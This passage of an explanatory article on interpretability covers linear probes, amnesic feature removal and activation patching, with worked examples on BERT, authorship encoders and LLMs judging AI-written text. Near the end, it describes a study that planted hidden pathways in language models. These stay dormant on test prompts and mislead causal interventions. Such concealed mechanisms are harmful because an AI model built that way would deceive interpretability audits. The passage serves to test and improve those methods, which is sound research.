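| Part of speech (12 labels) | 92.3 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entity | 93.5 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

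A probe detected phrase boundaries with accuracy well above the 59% it would get by always giving the same answer, but removing this feature did no harm. Across the six features, probe accuracy barely correlated with the damage from removal, though six is a very small sample.

Elazar and colleagues also removed features at earlier layers and let the rest of BERT run. Probes could read coarse part of speech at every layer with over 80% accuracy, but removing it did by far the most damage at layer 11 of 12, where it lowered BERT's word-prediction accuracy by about 41 percentage points. When they hid the word BERT had to predict, removal did the most damage around layer 3 and at layer 12, although probes could read part of speech accurately only towards the end. Removing a feature could therefore do the most damage long after the feature became readable, or before a linear probe could read it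 well.

A small effect from removing a feature in an early layer doesn't prove that the network ignores it there. The method deletes only what a linear rule can extract, so later layers can rebuild the feature from what is left. When BERT's input included the word, removing part of speech from any of the first seven layers lowered the accuracy of probes on later layers by only 6 to 13 points.

The size of these effects depends heavily on how researchers remove the feature. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated the experiment for three of the features. For grammatical relations and detailed parts of speech, deleting random directions hurt word prediction more than deleting the feature did, so the original method gave no evidence that BERT uses either one. They then deleted only the directions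 in which the class averages differ, one per class. Removing detailed parts of speech this way lowered word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 65.4%, while removing 45 random directions left it at 93.9%. BERT does use parts of speech, but much less than the original result of 12.3% accuracy suggested.

For a label with two classes, such as AI and human, the difference between the class averages is a single direction. Deleting that direction should do little general damage, which makes the test easier to interpret.

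### A probe's direction may not be the one the model uses

Even when a model uses a feature, the probe may rely on other parts of the activations. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, examined a probe on Gemma-2-9B-Instruct that predicts whether a statement is true. They used a sparse autoencoder to split the activations into more specific features, then ranked these by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how strongly small changes to them affected the model's answer. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists.

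Removing 54 features that both the probe and the model relied on changed 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. When the researchers chose the features using half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap was smaller, with the shared features changing 12% of answers and the probe-only features 8.5%. The gap is also partly a result of the selection method, because the shared features were chosen in part for their effect on the answer. Still, a feature's weight in the probe was a poor guide to its effect on the model.

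*Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) traces this kind of mismatch to noise in regression probes. In a limited sample, even a direction that the network doesn't use correlates slightly with the label, and a probe without a penalty can give it a large weight. The paper recommends choosing the penalty by testing how well interventions along the probe's direction work. That penalty may be stronger than the best one for finding a weak feature such as a typo, so a researcher may need one probe to measure readability and another to test use. Models can also differ in how much a readable direction affects their output. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that relations between general and specific concepts were linearly readable in four models, but the directions often had little influence on the word predictions of one of them, Qwen3 14B.

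### How activation patching works

Activation patching inserts information instead of removing it. For typos, it could work as follows:

1. Run the model on the correctly spelled text and save its activations.
2. Run it on the misspelled text.
3. Run the misspelled text again, but at one layer replace the activation at the misspelled word with the saved one. Let the remaining layers run as usual.
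4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the correct text.

If s is some measure of the output, such as the score for the right answer, then

Recovery = (s_patched − s_misspelled) / (s_correct − s_misspelled) × 100%

Suppose the score is 0.8 for the correct text, 0.5 for the misspelled text and 0.74 after patching. Patching has recovered 0.24 of the 0.3 difference, or 80%. If patching the word at layer 5 restores the output but patching it at layer 15 does nothing, the effect of the typo must have spread to later positions between those layers. A probe at the word could still detect the typo many layers after that. The two texts need the same number of tokens so that their positions match, which again requires splitting the correct word into pieces.

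### Same probe results, different depths of use

In *Where Does Authorship Signal Emerge in Encoder-Based Language Models?*, Kulumba, Vimont and colleagues (2026) directly compared probes with patching. The task was to recognise whether the same people wrote two passages, not whether an AI wrote them. The passages came from scholarly papers, and the wrong candidates came from the same field so that topic would not reveal who wrote them.

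All the models they trained started from ModernBERT, a recent BERT-like model, and had the same training data and loss. They differed only in how they compared passages. One method averages the activations of all tokens in each passage and takes the cosine between the two averages. The other, called late interaction, compares individual tokens:

s = Σ_i max_j cos(a_i, p_j)

Here a_i is the activation of token i in the first passage, and p_j is the activation of token j in the second. Each token in the first passage is matched to the most similar token in the second, and the score is the sum of these similarities. A variant first averages the activations of neighbouring tokens in pairs.

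The researchers measured performance by Recall@20, the share of matching texts that appear in a model's top 20 results. For comparison, they included E5, a search model not trained on authorship.

| Comparison method | Recall@20 | Best R² for word length | Layer where authorship consolidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 0.121 | 0.575 | 10 |
| Token by token | 0.485 | 0.580 | 16 |
| Pairs of tokens | 0.497 | 0.579 | 15 |
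| E5 (averaging) | 0.167 | 0.576 | not measured |

Token-level comparison did four times as well as averaging, but the better models had not made the probed stylistic features any easier to read. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes at every layer to predict features such as average word length, punctuation and the frequency of function words like "the". The results at each layer were nearly identical in all the models, including E5. However, the probes covered only nine kinds of stylistic feature and read the average over all tokens, so the models may still have differed in other features or in individual tokens.

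The patching experiment used sets of three passages: an anchor, a passage by the same authors and a passage by different authors. The researchers ran the different-author passage through the model, replaced its activations at one layer with those from the same-author passage, and checked how the score against the anchor changed. Percentage recovery was unstable because the two passages' scores were often very close. If they are 0.52 and 0.50, a patched score of 0.56 gives a recovery of 300%. The researchers therefore mainly measured how often the model still ranked the same-author passage first after patching. They called the first layer where this share exceeded 0.75 the consolidation point.

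In the model that used averaging, the share rose above 0.5 around layer 9 and was close to 1 by layer 13. In the model that used token-level comparison, it stayed below 0.5 until about layer 15 and reached at least 0.9 by layer 20. The patching results therefore differed by about six layers, even though the two models' probe curves were almost the same. The averaging model also learned how much weight to give each layer, but this reportedly makes little difference to performance.

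The exact layer numbers are harder to interpret. Everything above a patched layer depends only on the activations at that layer, so if the patch had replaced all of them, the rest of the model would have processed the same-author passage as usual and recovery would have been complete at every layer. The published curves are very different. Either the patch left some of the different-author activations in place or the ranking measured something slightly different. The gap still suggests that the models use their layers differently, but it is less clear that authorship "consolidates" at layer 10 or 16.

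Kulumba and colleagues explain the gap by how training adjusts each token. With averaging over m tokens, the gradient for token j, which determines how training changes its activation, is

∂s/∂a_j = (1/m) · ∂s/∂ā

where ā is the average. Every token gets the same gradient, so training can't strengthen the most revealing tokens selectively. The model has to arrange the information about the authors so that it survives averaging, which the researchers expect to happen in the middle layers. With token-level comparison, a token in the second passage gets a gradient only if it is the best match for some token in the first, and the model can keep refining individual tokens up to the last layers.

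The explanation fits the order of the results but doesn't strictly predict it. The gradients show which tokens training changes, but the averaging happens only at the end, so the model could still gather the information in its last layers. The selectivity also applies only to the second passage, because every token in the first has a best match and so gets a gradient.

The depth also changed during training. In the averaging model, recovery was at first concentrated in the top layers, then began at layer 15 after 3,000 training steps, at layer 13 after 10,000 and at layer 9 by the end. In the token-level model, recovery moved to later layers. It peaked in layers 5 to 10 after 1,500 steps, perhaps because the model was matching identical words, and was concentrated from layer 19 upwards by step 5,000.

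The experiment used only 148 sets of passages, divided into three groups by difficulty, and the researchers patched only the sets that a model had ranked correctly. This left 28 to 49 per group, enough to detect a gap of six layers but not a gap of one or two. They also tested only one underlying model. Still, the result is a reason for caution about AI-text detectors, because the way a detector combines its tokens could change which layers affect its verdict without changing the probe curve for punctuation or spelling.

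### When the answer contradicts the probe

Laubrock found a larger gap between what probes can read from a model and what the model uses by asking language models directly whether a human or an AI had written a text. The score was the difference between the log probabilities of the German words for "AI" and "human". Laubrock calculated d′ from this score to put the answers and the probes on the same scale.

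Unlike the probes' scores, the models' answers were often close to chance or ranked human texts as more likely to be AI than AI texts. After post-training, the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, Qwen3-8B had a d′ of −1.01 on the newspaper texts, compared with a median of 2.66 for the probes. In about three out of four pairs of one human and one AI text, it leaned more towards "AI" for the human text. A general tendency to answer "human" can't explain this, because it would shift the scores of all texts equally.

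In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts and only the strength of its preference varied, so the models didn't necessarily give many wrong answers. On the chat messages, most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI. The AI messages in this collection were less formal than the students' messages, so the models had the relevant information but applied the wrong rule.

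Post-training made the answers worse in 14 of 18 comparisons, lowering d′ by an average of 0.34. To find out which layers were responsible, Laubrock combined the lower layers of one saved version of a model with the upper layers of another. The table gives the d′ of the answers on the textbook summaries for two 32-layer models, before and after fine-tuning on example conversations.

| Combination | Apertus 1.5 8B | OLMo 2 7B |
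|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.43 | −0.12 |
| Fine-tuned model | −0.04 | −0.50 |
| Early layers from the base model, the rest fine-tuned | 0.59 (first 8 layers) | −0.01 (first 16 layers) |
| Early layers fine-tuned, the rest from the base model | −0.50 (first 8 layers) | −0.48 (first 6 layers) |

In both models, the early layers largely determined how well the answers separated the texts. On the chats, using the base model's early layers again removed most or all of the effect of fine-tuning, but using the fine-tuned model's first eight layers was not enough to produce it. Some combinations also behaved unlike either original model. For example, Apertus with only its first layer taken from the fine-tuned model had a d′ of 0.73, better than both.

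On the text itself, a probe trained on one version worked almost as well on the other, with an average loss in d′ of at most 0.15 at any depth. This result is most informative for the chats, because many probes on the other two collections already scored near the maximum. At the last position, where the model forms its answer, the loss grew to between 0.7 and 1.9 in the upper third of the network.

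Laubrock then patched activations from one version into the other. At layer 16, replacing the activations of the text had no effect on the answers, while replacing those of the question and the prompt for an answer transferred essentially the whole difference. In Apertus, the text activations carried part of the difference up to layer 12. Patching shows where the information is at a given layer, but an earlier layer may have computed it.

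These results weaken the argument that, because fine-tuning changes the final layers most, a detector would learn to use typos there. The largest weight changes don't necessarily have the largest effect on the output, and in Laubrock's models much of the effect came from early layers.

A training experiment by Laubrock showed how much a model's answers about authorship can differ from what probes find. Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on ordinary conversations, with or without about 2,000 correctly labelled examples of human and AI news. The examples raised the d′ of the model's answers on the newspaper texts from −0.06 to 2.18, but lowered it on the chats from 0.04 to −0.58. Probes could still read the authorship of the chats almost as well as in the base model (1.32 compared with 1.42). The model had learned to use signs of AI authorship from news that were misleading in chats.

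The gap between what a probe can read and what the model's answers reflect also appears outside authorship, and post-training can close it. For negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", a probe on the Apertus base model separated true from false perfectly, while the model's own answers tended to rate false statements as more likely to be true than true ones (d′ = −0.88). After fine-tuning, the answers also separated them perfectly.

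### What interventions can get wrong

Removal and patching can put a network into states it never reaches on ordinary text. Suppose human texts score about 8 along some direction and AI texts about 10. The deletion formula gives both a score of 0, which is far from the score of any real text. Later layers may then respond to this unusual value instead of the missing information. Setting both scores to their average, 9, would be safer.

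*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows that patching can also produce activations outside a model's usual range. For example, if activations are pairs of numbers that all lie within a distance of 1 from the origin, taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the origin. In real models, three common kinds of intervention moved activations away from their usual range. This shift is harmless if later layers ignore it. But it can activate a pathway that the model never normally uses, and the output may still be the one the researcher expected.

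*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested how easily researchers could notice when an intervention changes a model's answer through a pathway the model doesn't normally use. Liu and Chen added hidden pathways to four language models. These pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts but could respond to interventions. One intervention method searched for the direction that best changed the answer. On a pronoun task, when the planted pathway drove individual neurons outside their normal range, 81 to 100% of this method's successes relied mainly on that pathway. Measuring the distance from the patched activation to the nearest ordinary activations did not identify the misleading successes.

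A better test limited every later neuron to its normal range and measured how much of the effect disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on unusual neuron activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% on a grammar task, but only for interventions found by a search that had to avoid the directions the model normally uses. The problem therefore seems rare in ordinary patching, though the test often misses pathways that combine neurons in unusual ways while keeping each one within its normal range.

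Patching a whole activation from a correctly spelled version of the same text avoids part of this risk because the inserted vector comes from a real run, but its combination with the surrounding activations can still be new. If the patch has no effect on the output, the model may not use the typo, or other positions may already have copied the information before the patched layer.
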